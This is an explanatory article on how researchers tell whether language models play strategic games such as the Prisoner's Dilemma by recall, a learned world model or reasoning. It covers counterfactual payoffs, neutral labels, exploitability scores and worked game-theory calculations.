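# Do language models play strategic games by recall, a learned world model or reasoning? How to tell

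## The three accounts and what each predicts

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text how text continues. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys studies in which these models bluff at Werewolf, bargain, set prices, bid at auctions and choose moves in the small abstract games that economists use. Playing well in these settings takes strategic competence, the ability to choose moves that do well when the outcome also depends on what other players do. Researchers have three competing explanations of how language models do this. A model may recall games and advice from its training data. It may have learned from text how situations and agents behave, and use this world model to choose a move. Or it may work out the move, usually in writing, before it answers.

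The accounts differ in what they predict about a model's next game. If a model plays only by recall, it will have nothing to recall when a negotiation or crisis exercise presents a situation nobody has written about. A model that depends on written reasoning will play worse when its operator shortens that reasoning to save time or money.

All language models work by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge amount of text and adjust its internal weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions and, in many recent models, to write out its reasoning before answering. When someone asks the model a question, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network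 again. Each run is called a forward pass.

A model that plays a game well is predicting the next token, but that description leaves open the mechanism. It could predict the winning move in a chess game because it had stored that game, because it kept track of the pieces, or because it searched ahead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls it the "Re-description Fallacy" to say that such a model is only predicting the next token.

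### One move, three explanations

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most widely studied game of all. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, use the standard points:

| Player 1's move | If Player 2 defects | If Player 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 1 point each | 5 for Player 1, 0 for Player 2 |
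| **Cooperate** | 0 for Player 1, 5 for Player 2 | 3 points each |

A grid like this is a payoff matrix. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it scores higher whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A player who switched alone would drop from 1 point to 0. The dilemma is that both players would get 3 points if they both cooperated.

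In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on a single round of this game, ten times each. Eight defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, mixed its choices.

Each account can explain the eight defectors. On the recall account, a model could be repeating what textbooks, lecture notes and blog posts have said for decades, that the rational choice is to defect. On the world-model account, it could hold an internal representation of two self-interested players and their payoffs, and pick the move that fits. On the reasoning account, it could compare 5 with 3 and 1 with 0. All three lead to the same answer, so more defections would not help anyone choose between them.

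Whether a model cooperates is no better evidence of how it chooses its moves. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 well-known games. The models scored similarly on coordination and depth of strategic thinking but differed widely in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes the difference mainly to how each company trains its models. If that is right, a model may cooperate even when it correctly represents that defecting pays, and its move reflects a trained disposition more than any method of choosing.

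Researchers also use games in which no single move is safe. In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin; one player wins a point from the other if the sides match and loses a point if they do not. This is a zero-sum game, since whatever one player wins the other loses. A player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. In equilibrium both players use a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities over moves, here half heads and half tails. Always showing heads gives up a full point per round against the best reply, compared with equilibrium play, and that loss is the strategy's exploitability. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, compute it for a pair of mixed strategies, *p* for the row player and *q* for the column player, in a matrix *A* of the row player's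 payoffs:

exploitability = max*ᵢ* (*Aq*)*ᵢ* − min*ⱼ* (*p*ᵀ*A*)*ⱼ*

The left-hand term is what the row player could earn with the best reply to *q*. The right-hand term is what the row player earns when the column player makes the best reply to *p*. The difference is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, so a researcher can score an answer without choosing a particular equilibrium to compare it with.

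A game has hidden information when a player must choose without seeing something that affects the result, such as the other player's cards in poker. Chess has no hidden information. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the hidden information is usually the rule the opponent follows, which the player can infer only from the opponent's past moves.

### Recall

The crudest form of the recall account is easy to refute. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines memorisation as reproducing a previously seen sequence almost token for token, in a way that survives only small changes of wording. Many models still play sensibly when an experimenter rewords a game.

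The serious version of the recall account allows for close matches. Nwadike and colleagues describe an intermediate ability they call comprehension, which relies on associations learned from text that hold up under paraphrase but involves no step-by-step search. In their example from school mathematics, a model that has seen three problems of a certain type may have to work out the fourth, but one that has seen ten thousand can complete the next as a familiar pattern. Contamination usually means that a test's items or answers appear in the training data, and Nwadike and colleagues extend the term to training on many problems of the same type. By that definition, the Prisoner's Dilemma must be among the most contaminated tests.

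The most direct support for this version comes from Nie and colleagues, who generated random zero-sum payoff matrices, without names or stories, and asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for equilibrium strategies. Even on the best of four attempts, the model came close to equilibrium in only 34 per cent of games with two moves per player, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five. They state that the same model is perfect on textbook games, but they do not tabulate those results. They also required the answer to be just a pair of number lists, so the model may have failed as easily from lack of room to work as from lack of a memorised answer. The drop is therefore evidence against stored knowledge of equilibria in general, but it is weak evidence about what the model could have worked out if allowed to write intermediate steps.

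When designing a test, it matters even more whether a model remembers a solution or a procedure. One example is backward induction in a Prisoner's Dilemma of exactly ten rounds. In round ten nobody can punish a defection afterwards, so both players should defect. Both know this in round nine, so cooperating then won't lead to cooperation in round ten, and they should defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. A model could have stored the conclusion ("in a finite game, defect throughout") or the method ("start at the end and work backwards"), and the method also applies to games that no training document mentions.

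Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found traces of this difference in training data. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. Among the 500 most influential documents, they found the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. They almost never found the answers to the mathematical questions. Instead, they found documents that demonstrate the same kind of calculation with other numbers, and a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of its type. The tasks were school arithmetic and algebra, so the result may not carry over to games unchanged. But it does show that "the model got this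 from its training data" can mean either that the data contained the answer or that they demonstrated how to work it out.

Actual play can be hard to assign to either account. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro kept its cooperation rate above 54 per cent through round nine, then dropped to zero in round ten. The textbook solution and the textbook procedure carried to its end both call for defection from the start, so this play matches neither. Affonso compares it with a known equilibrium in which players build a reputation and then exploit it. It also fits the folk advice to be nice until the last round, which a model could have picked up from many sources.

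### World model

People use "world model" in several senses, some much weaker than others. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that the network's internal activity contain the state of the world in a form that a simple function can read off. Their definition doesn't include the ability to simulate what an action would do. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the stronger sense common in robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a world model predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. Strategy needs something close to the stronger sense, an internal representation of a situation's state and of how moves or agents change it, which the model uses to choose.

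Li and colleagues add two conditions for saying that a network has a world model. It must do more than play accurately, because a program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a long table of move sequences, and nobody would call that table a model of the game. The network must also have worked out the representation itself. If an equally simple function could read the same facts straight from the input, finding them inside the network does not show that the network worked them out.

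Under the condition about the input, a representation of the *game's state* is of little use in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the prompt already contains the whole payoff matrix and there is no position to track. Such a representation is much more useful in a board game that the network receives only as a list of moves, which is why the best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network trained on Othello move sequences.

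A matrix game still leaves the other player's behavior unknown. Text is full of people who promise, threaten, retaliate and forgive, and a network that predicts text well may have to learn how such people behave. This gives a second variant of the account, a *model of other agents*. Li and colleagues discuss an early hint of such a model in a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The network contained a single unit that tracked whether the writer was pleased, and they treat the unit as a model of the writer's state of mind. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) looks for a similar model of an opponent in a strategic game. The experimenters had a language model play thirty rounds against one of five fixed strategies without telling it the name of the game or the opponent's type. They hypothesized that it would have to build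 a model of the opponent from the payoffs and the last ten rounds.

A different assumption about the opponent can change a model's move even when everything else stays the same. Kundu and colleagues told their models how similar the other player was to them, as a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and read the reasoning that followed. Some models took the score as the probability *p* that the other player would choose the same move. They then had to guess what a non-matching player would do. Most often they assumed that it always defects, and in a few cases that it does the opposite of whatever they do. With the standard points above, cooperating earns 3*p* on average under either guess. If a non-matching player always defects, defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more once *p* passes one third. If a non-matching player does the opposite, defecting earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*) on average, so cooperating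 earns more only when *p* passes five sevenths, about 71 per cent. For any score between about 33 and 71 per cent, two models that use the same payoffs and arithmetic but make different guesses should therefore choose different moves.

Finally, the model of the situation may be written out in the answer itself. In one rationale printed by Payne and Alloui-Cros, Gemini writes how often its opponent has defected and that the match has a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, then predicts another defection and defects. That text is a *spelled-out model*, with a state, a forecast about another agent and a choice that refers to both. It may copy a model already inside the network, or the network may have no such model until it writes the text. Sun and colleagues suggest that games rich in language are not always harder for language models than games given only as payoff matrices, because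 inference from the text can sometimes replace explicit computation.

### Reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search. The system starts from an input *x*, takes a step to reach an intermediate state *s*₁, uses *s*₁ to choose the next step, and continues until a stopping condition holds. Because each step and the decision to stop must depend on the results of earlier steps, a fixed sequence of five steps does not count as reasoning.

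This definition explains why researchers pay so much attention to written reasoning, or chain of thought, the text that a model produces before its answer. A forward pass sends the input through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike and colleagues use results from complexity theory to argue that one pass cannot in general carry out a search whose length grows with the problem. Writing removes this limit because the network can read its own intermediate results and continue from them. How far it gets then depends on its reasoning budget, the amount it may write before it has to move.

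However, the limit applies to problems that grow in size. Comparing two pairs of numbers is a fixed-size problem, and a network with dozens of layers can do that and perhaps look a few moves ahead. So the reasoning account also has a variant, unwritten computation, in which the network makes inferences or looks ahead without producing any text. In a small game, this would produce the same moves as written reasoning.

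Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without a built-in reasoning stage in a hundred one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas each. The reasoning model cooperated far less in two of the pairs. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 games and o1 in 16, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 and its "Thinking" version in 3. The difference was small in two other pairs. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 games and its reasoning sibling R1 in none, so a model can defect without a reasoning stage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let the experimenters switch on extended thinking in otherwise the same model, cooperated in 100 games without it and 96 with it. These are old models by now, and o1 and GPT-4o differ in their training as well as in how much they write.

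Payne and Alloui-Cros make the fullest case that written reasoning decides the move. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated game, in which language models played classic strategies and one another, and collected almost 32,000 decisions with a short rationale for each. They argue that the models could not have recalled the winning play, because matches between language models do not appear in the older literature, a player that moved at random added noise, and the chance that a match would end after each round varied (10, 25 or 75 per cent). These are good reasons to reject a remembered solution, but weaker reasons to reject a remembered procedure, such as "copy the other player's last move" or "defect if the game will probably end soon". Both are standard advice, and a model that followed them would respond to nearly everything the experimenters varied.

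### Where the accounts overlap

To look two moves ahead in chess, a player needs some representation of the position after the first move. This kind of reasoning depends on a world model, which would go unused without it. Human players seem to combine the two. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) treats people's judgements about unfamiliar games as the product of quick mental simulation. It compares those judgements, across 121 games, with the predictions of language models that answered directly, models that wrote a chain of thought, and o1. The predictions from o1 came closer than the other models' to people's judgements and to the theoretical values, but were still some way off.

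Recall and reasoning also overlap. When Kundu and colleagues raised the similarity score to 100 per cent, six of their nine models switched from always defecting to always cooperating, and their written reasoning increasingly used superrationality, the argument that if we think alike, my choice is evidence of yours. Douglas Hofstadter published that argument in the 1980s, so the models may well have remembered it, but they still had to recognise that it applied and use the similarity score in it.

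For these reasons, an experimenter can ask which part of the process, when altered, changes the model's move. The broader question of which account is true of a model in general is rarely useful.

### Predictions

The table sets each account against five manipulations. The recall column covers remembered solutions only.

| Manipulation | Recall of a solution | World model | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
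| Change the payoffs so that another move is best | The model keeps playing the old move | The move changes to the new best one | The move changes to the new best one |
| Use an unseen game | Play falls to guesswork or a crude rule of thumb | Play holds up if the new game works like situations the model has learned to represent | Play holds up, and improves with a larger reasoning budget |
| Forbid written reasoning | No change | No change for an internal model; worse play for a spelled-out one | Written: worse play, above all in longer problems. Unwritten: no change |
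| Alter the internal state | No change, or general damage | The move fits the altered state | Unwritten: the move fits the altered state. Written: it does so only if the text draws on that state |
| Alter the written reasoning | No change | No change for an internal model; the move follows the edit for a spelled-out one | Written: the move follows the edit. Unwritten: no change |

The table has no column for a remembered procedure because it would duplicate the last one. A model that remembers backward induction and applies it to a new game behaves in every row like a model that worked the method out for itself. Evidence about training data, of the kind that Ruis and colleagues gathered, can help tell the two apart, and so can a game in which the familiar procedure gives a wrong answer.

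Changing the payoffs can reveal a remembered solution, but it can't distinguish a learned world model from reasoning, because those two accounts make the same prediction. The test works only if the change reverses the best move. In the matrix above, lowering the 5s to 2 and raising the 0s to 2 makes cooperation dominant, so a model that still defects is probably recalling the original solution. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the best move. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that most models nevertheless moved away from the textbook strategies as the stakes rose, and that Grok went from mostly defecting to overwhelmingly cooperating. None of the three accounts, in its simple form, predicts these shifts.

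Success at an unseen game is evidence against recall, but it doesn't favor either a learned world model or reasoning unless the experimenter also varies the reasoning budget. Failure is harder to interpret because it could mean that the model had no solution to recall, that its world model does not extend to the new rules, or that its reasoning ran out of budget. The random matrices used by Nie and colleagues have this problem.

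An experimenter can prevent written reasoning by restricting the answer. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the models played a hundred rounds of an unnamed game and could reply only with a single token, B or Y. Good play under this rule shows that the model did not need written reasoning, but not whether it used recall, an internal world model or unwritten computation, because all three have "no change" in the row for this test.

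Altering a model's internal state distinguishes recall from the other accounts, but not a world model from look-ahead that the model doesn't write out, because look-ahead also has to start from some representation of the position. To tell those two apart, an experimenter would have to find and change an intermediate result, such as the predicted position two moves later. An experiment that crosses several manipulations distinguishes the accounts better than one that uses a single manipulation.

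Altering the written reasoning should change the move whether the language model relies on a world model it has spelled out or on written reasoning, so this test doesn't distinguish the two. But if the experimenter replaces "so I should defect" with "so I should cooperate", a language model that merely follows the last instruction it reads will also change its move. A stricter test is to change a premise, such as the number of times the opponent has defected, and leave the language model to draw the conclusion.

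## Changing the payoffs, names and horizon of familiar games

The simplest way to test for recall is to change a familiar game. The result means little unless the experimenter first works out what good play looks like in the changed game and how much a player loses by sticking to the old answer.

### Scoring play in an altered game

The famous solution to matching pennies is to play each move half the time. The zero-sum game below looks similar but has different payoffs. The numbers are the row player's points.

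| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the row player chooses Row 1 with probability *p*. This earns an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points against Column 1 and −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* against Column 2. If one average is lower, the column player can choose that column every time. The row player therefore does best by making them equal, which gives *p* = 2/5 and an average of 0.2 points per round whatever the column player does. The same calculation for the column player gives a probability of 2/5 for Column 1.

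A model that remembers the even split from matching pennies and plays it here earns 0.5 on average against Column 1 but 0 against Column 2. An observant opponent will choose Column 2, so the model is guaranteed only 0, whereas equilibrium play guarantees 0.2. If both players split evenly, the column player is making a mistake too, because the row player could switch to Row 1 and earn 0.5. The exploitability formula then gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from the row player's error and 0.3 from the column player's.

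Whether 0.5 counts as a failure depends on the cut-off. Nie and colleagues divide exploitability by twice the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, and count an answer as a success if the result is below 0.10. The gap here is 3, so an even split, with an exploitability of 0.5, scores 0.5/6, or about 0.083, and passes. They also tested fixed rules on random matrices with two moves per player. An even split succeeded in 18 per cent of these games, and always picking the single move with the best worst case succeeded in 72 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. An experimenter should run a few such rules on the altered games first, since a model's score is hard to interpret without that comparison.

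Distance from the equilibrium is a poor way to score a model when payoffs change, because a small change in payoffs can move the equilibrium a long way. Exploitability changes more gradually. Nie and colleagues prove that if no payoff moves by more than *d*, the exploitability of a given pair of strategies moves by at most 2*d*. In their example, the payoffs of matching pennies shrink towards zero. Playing heads half the time is the only equilibrium until the payoffs reach exactly zero, when every strategy is an equilibrium and a solver may return "always heads". A model that still played heads half the time would then be far from the solver's answer, although its exploitability would be zero.

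*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses an altered rock-paper-scissors. When rock beats scissors, the winner gets 4 points and the loser 0. The other two wins pay 3 to 1, and a tie pays 2 each. In equilibrium, a player chooses rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player who chooses each move a third of the time, as in the standard game's equilibrium, averages 5/3 points, while the new equilibrium mix averages 2.

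The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier to score because it has a dominant move. Its payoffs have standard letters: *T* (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, *R* (reward) for mutual cooperation, *P* (punishment) for mutual defection and *S* (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The textbook values are *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0. Lowering *T* to 2 and raising *S* to 2, as described earlier, makes cooperation dominant. Each habitual defection then earns exactly 1 point less than cooperating would, with 2 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 2 against a defector.

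That works well for a model that usually defects, but a model that usually cooperates passes without changing its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5 per cent of its Prisoner's Dilemma choices in Affonso's study, and the same trained disposition could earn it a perfect score here. The same model should therefore play both versions, since a fixed habit can be right in only one of them.

### Changing one thing at a time

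The method comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023), which tested models on counterfactual tasks. These are familiar tasks with an assumption changed so that a remembered answer is no longer correct. A game's payoffs, names and horizon can all be changed, but only some of these changes affect the solution.

| Change | Effect on the solution | A shift in play suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, so that another move is best | Reverses it | The model is responding to the payoffs |
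| All payoffs multiplied by a positive number, or raised by the same amount | None | Sensitivity to the size of the numbers |
| Names of the actions | None | Associations with the words |
| Order of the options | None | A preference for a position in the list |
| Story around the game | None if one move is dominant | Associations with the story |
| Chance that the game continues | Depends on the payoffs | The model is taking the future into account |

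The experimenter changes one item in a game, solves both versions, and runs each many times. Suppose a model defects in 95 of 100 rounds of the original dilemma and 60 of 100 rounds of a version in which cooperation dominates. The solution has changed from defection to cooperation, but the model's defection rate has fallen by only 35 percentage points, and it still loses an average of 0.6 payoff points per round. Changes that leave the solution the same, such as renaming the actions, show how much the model's play shifts for no strategic reason. If renaming also shifts play by 35 percentage points, the shift in the altered game may have nothing to do with the payoffs.

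A model that misreads the new rules will fail for reasons unrelated to recall. The experimenter can check for this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, how many points each player gets for each pair of moves and which move scores more against each choice by the opponent. If the model answers correctly but still plays as it would in the original game, recall becomes a plausible explanation.

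In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in English and Vietnamese. They multiplied all the payoffs by 0.1, 1 or 10, which doesn't change the game's solution. As the stakes shrank, GPT-4o defected more and Mistral Large defected less, while Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. But it is hard to tell whether the models took the payoffs as rewards or penalties, because the paper is inconsistent about this. In the basic version, Option A leads to 6 or 0 and Option B to 10 or 2. The paper's text orders these numbers as rewards, which would make B the defection. Its analysis counts A as the defection and adds up the totals as penalties, which makes sense only if players want low numbers. The matrix printed for the smallest stakes also swaps the two unequal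 outcomes. This may be only a misprint, but if the models saw it, the dominant move changed along with the stakes. Huynh and colleagues themselves suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese for the smallest stakes, tried to maximise its penalties.

It also helps to know whether the model has recognised the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* leaves out the name and the prison story and calls the two actions blue and yellow, but a model may still recognise the game from its well-known payoffs. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) asks each model, outside the game, to name the experiment from its instructions. He also adds the name to the prompt in a separate condition to see whether it changes how the model plays.

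The order of the options can matter more than the payoffs. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Order also misled him about a coordination game in which 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs and try to settle on a shared name. All the copies had seen the ten names in the same order, and they seemed to agree without negotiating. When each copy got its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. The quick agreement had come largely from a built-in preference that the copies shared, which an observer could easily have mistaken for strategic skill or for recall of the published experiment.

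### Neutral names and new stories

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study to give the moves neutral names. It used 144 different two-player, two-move games, called the moves F and J, and described only the payoffs. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played one another in 1,224 games of ten rounds each and could answer only with a single token. The models did best in games where one outcome was best for both players. They also did well in Prisoner's Dilemma-type games but poorly in games that required coordination.

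These rankings depend on how Akata and colleagues kept score. They divided a player's points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. With the textbook payoffs, two players who always defect would each score 20 per cent, although neither could gain by switching alone. A player who always defects against a constant cooperator would score 100 per cent. Unlike exploitability, this score depends on the opponent's generosity as well as the player's skill.

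Akata and colleagues also paired GPT-4 with an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated ever after. GPT-4 never cooperated again, even when they reordered the options, gave them other letters or numbers, or replaced points with dollars or coins. So its behaviour didn't depend on the word "defect" or on one particular prompt. GPT-4 could still have recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs, or followed a remembered rule of retaliation. It could equally have calculated its best reply, since constant defection earns the most in a game of known length against a player who will cooperate regardless.

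GPT-4 did return to cooperation, in round three, when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. A fixed rule of never forgiving can't explain that, though the advice to forgive mistakes is familiar from writing about the game. GPT-4 also didn't play well just because a game was famous. In the Battle of the Sexes, a textbook coordination game in which two people want to meet but prefer different places, it failed to coordinate with a partner who alternated between the two.

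Stories are harder to control than labels. People make different choices when an experimenter calls the same game a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour. Lorè and Heydari looked for a similar effect in language models in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) and found that GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 adjusted to both the structure of the game and the story around it. Adjusting to the story can be reasonable, because a story about a community may be a reason to expect cooperation from the other player, and in many games that expectation changes the best reply. It doesn't change the best reply in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection earns more against either move, so the effect of a story is easiest to interpret in a game with a dominant move.

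The choice of words can also add a moral judgement. Bin Tareaf renames the two actions "acting fairly" and "exploiting", and counts this as a change of content. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares a plain description of the dilemma with a moralised one and one about risk. Even a description of the player can affect the result. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus played better when the prompt gave them a female identity. No account of strategic competence predicts that effect, so its size gives a rough idea of how large a response to new payoffs must be before it can be called strategic.

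### Payoffs that change the answer

Every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has the same solution, whatever its payoffs. A model that has stored "defect" for the whole class therefore needs no information about the instance, and new payoffs will not expose it unless they turn the game into a different one. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses four classic and eleven randomly generated games, argues that no leak from the training data can occur, because a classic game is a class of games and not one specific item. Few documents will contain the exact payoffs of a new instance, but the solution to the class can still leak.

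Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) tested new payoffs more broadly in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, using five sets of payoffs for each of seven types of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. They had Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code, choose the best reply. In some conditions, the prompt also contained two simpler games with worked reasoning that went through the possible moves ("search"), calculated what each was worth ("values") and picked the best. The table gives the number of correct choices in games where players move simultaneously, games where they move in turn, and games with two stages.

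| Prompt | Simultaneous (of 35) | In turn (of 35) | Two stages (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, answer only | 10 | 21 | 9 |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Two examples, answer only | 13 | 25 | 8 |
| Worked examples | 35 | 35 | 27 |
| Worked examples without the search steps | 23 | 26 | 15 |
| Worked examples without the values | 31 | 24 | 14 |

The improvement from 10 to 35 shows that Codex could apply a procedure to payoffs it had not seen, but not that it already had the procedure, because the prompt supplied it. The task also required Codex to anticipate the opponent only to a limited extent. The instructions described a naive opponent, who assumes that the other player picks at random and so chooses the move with the higher average payoff for itself. Codex had to find that move and then choose the best reply. The initial score of 10 is well below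 the 17 or 18 that tossing a coin would get, which points to a systematic error, such as a preference for one label, that new payoffs alone would not reveal.

Nie and colleagues found that examples can also hurt performance. Three solved games in the prompt reduced Qwen3.5-9B's success on random matrices with two moves per player from 34 to 10 per cent. They think the examples encouraged the model to match a template. The two results are compatible, because Qwen had to answer with bare lists of numbers, while Codex could write out the steps that its examples had demonstrated. When Codex had to answer directly, two examples helped only a little in simultaneous games (13 correct instead of 10). Examples added to make sure a model has understood the rules may therefore also teach it a procedure or give it a misleading pattern to copy.

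Another check for contamination is to vary a game's settings and see whether play adjusts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* with GAMA-Bench, a set of eight classic multiplayer games, using ten copies of GPT-3.5. They judged that play held up under new settings in five of the eight games. It did not in the El Farol Bar game, where going out is worthwhile only if the bar isn't too full, because the copies went about half the time whatever the bar's capacity. In the public goods game, where players pay into a shared pot that is multiplied and divided equally, the copies contributed about as much as before even when the pot returned nothing.

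Neither failure looks like recall of the published solution, which is to contribute nothing in the public goods game and to go 60 per cent of the time in the standard version of the bar game. GPT-3.5 did neither. When a model's play doesn't respond to a change in the game, the experimenter has to compare it with the specific answer the model is supposed to have remembered. If the two don't match, the model may just have a crude default, or may not understand the rules.

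One of the five supposed successes is also doubtful. In "guess two thirds of the average", each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. Huang and colleagues compared the model's average guesses with those in an experiment on people:

| Target | People's average | GPT-3.5's average |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the average | 27.05 | 34.59 |
| Two thirds of the average | 36.73 | 34.59 |
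| Four thirds of the average | 60.12 | 74.92 |

They conclude that the model behaves more like people than like an equilibrium player. But when the target fell from two thirds of the average to half, people lowered their guesses, while GPT-3.5's average guess stayed the same to two decimal places. The equilibrium is 0 in both versions, so it can't be used to judge which response is better.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Codex are years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The evidence on reasoning models is newer, but there is less of it. Jia and colleagues tested 22 models in a range of games and found the deepest strategic reasoning in o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. Longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions, however. These results compare the models with one another and do not show whether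 any of them would abandon a remembered answer.

Bin Tareaf comes closer to the test needed here. He ran twelve open-weight models through four versions of five well-known experiments: the original, one with a new story and labels, one that changed both the presentation and the numbers, and one whose payoffs make the familiar result unprofitable. The ultimatum game is the most revealing. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. In the original, a rejection leaves both with nothing, so accepting any positive offer earns more than rejecting it, although people often turn down low offers. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above.

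The same model played both roles, so a model that always offered 50 would never face an offer for which the old and new answers differ. Bin Tareaf therefore also gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each in both versions. Only one model put its threshold where the new payoff required. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. Another had a clear threshold only in the altered game, but at the level typical of people.

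The location of the threshold is a better measure here than the number of correct decisions. Of the nine offers, six are below 40 and two are above, so a model that rejected everything would be right in six of those eight cases, or 75 per cent. That would meet the standard Bin Tareaf uses elsewhere, which classifies a model as following the payoffs if at least 70 per cent of its decisions fit them.

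R1-Distill was the only model that got it right and the only one with reasoning training. The reasoning account predicts this, but a single model is weak support, since R1-Distill also differs from the other eleven in other ways. It also completed only part of the full set of experiments. Some of the others were Qwen3 models with an optional deliberation mode, which Bin Tareaf left off throughout. Running the nine offers with that mode on and off would test the effect of reasoning within one model.

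### Changing the horizon

An experimenter can also change how long a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is likely to last. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Let *δ* be the probability that the match continues after each round, and suppose the opponent plays grim trigger, meaning it cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match.

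A player who always cooperates earns *R* in every round, for an expected total of

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *δ*)

A player who defects from the start earns *T* once and *P* from then on:

*T* + *δP* + *δ*²*P* + … = *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*)

Cooperation is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives *R* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δP*, and rearranging gives the threshold:

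*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the textbook payoffs, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half. Raising *P* from 1 to 2.5 leaves the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, since 5 > 3 > 2.5 > 0, but increases the threshold to 2/2.5 = 0.8. Mutual defection is now a weaker punishment, so another round must be more likely for cooperation to be worthwhile.

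| Chance of ending after each round | *δ* | Always cooperate | Defect, *P* = 1 | Defect, *P* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | **30** | 14 | 27.5 |
| 25% | 0.75 | **12** | 8 | **12.5** |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | **5.3** | **5.8** |

The change in *P* should flip the answer from cooperation to defection when the match has a 25 per cent chance of ending, but not when the chance is 10 per cent. A model that has only learned to cooperate when a match will probably continue would cooperate in both versions at 25 per cent. A model that defects more whenever *P* rises would wrongly do so at 10 per cent too. Only a model that weighs the payoffs against the horizon should get all four cases right, although it could do so with a remembered formula.

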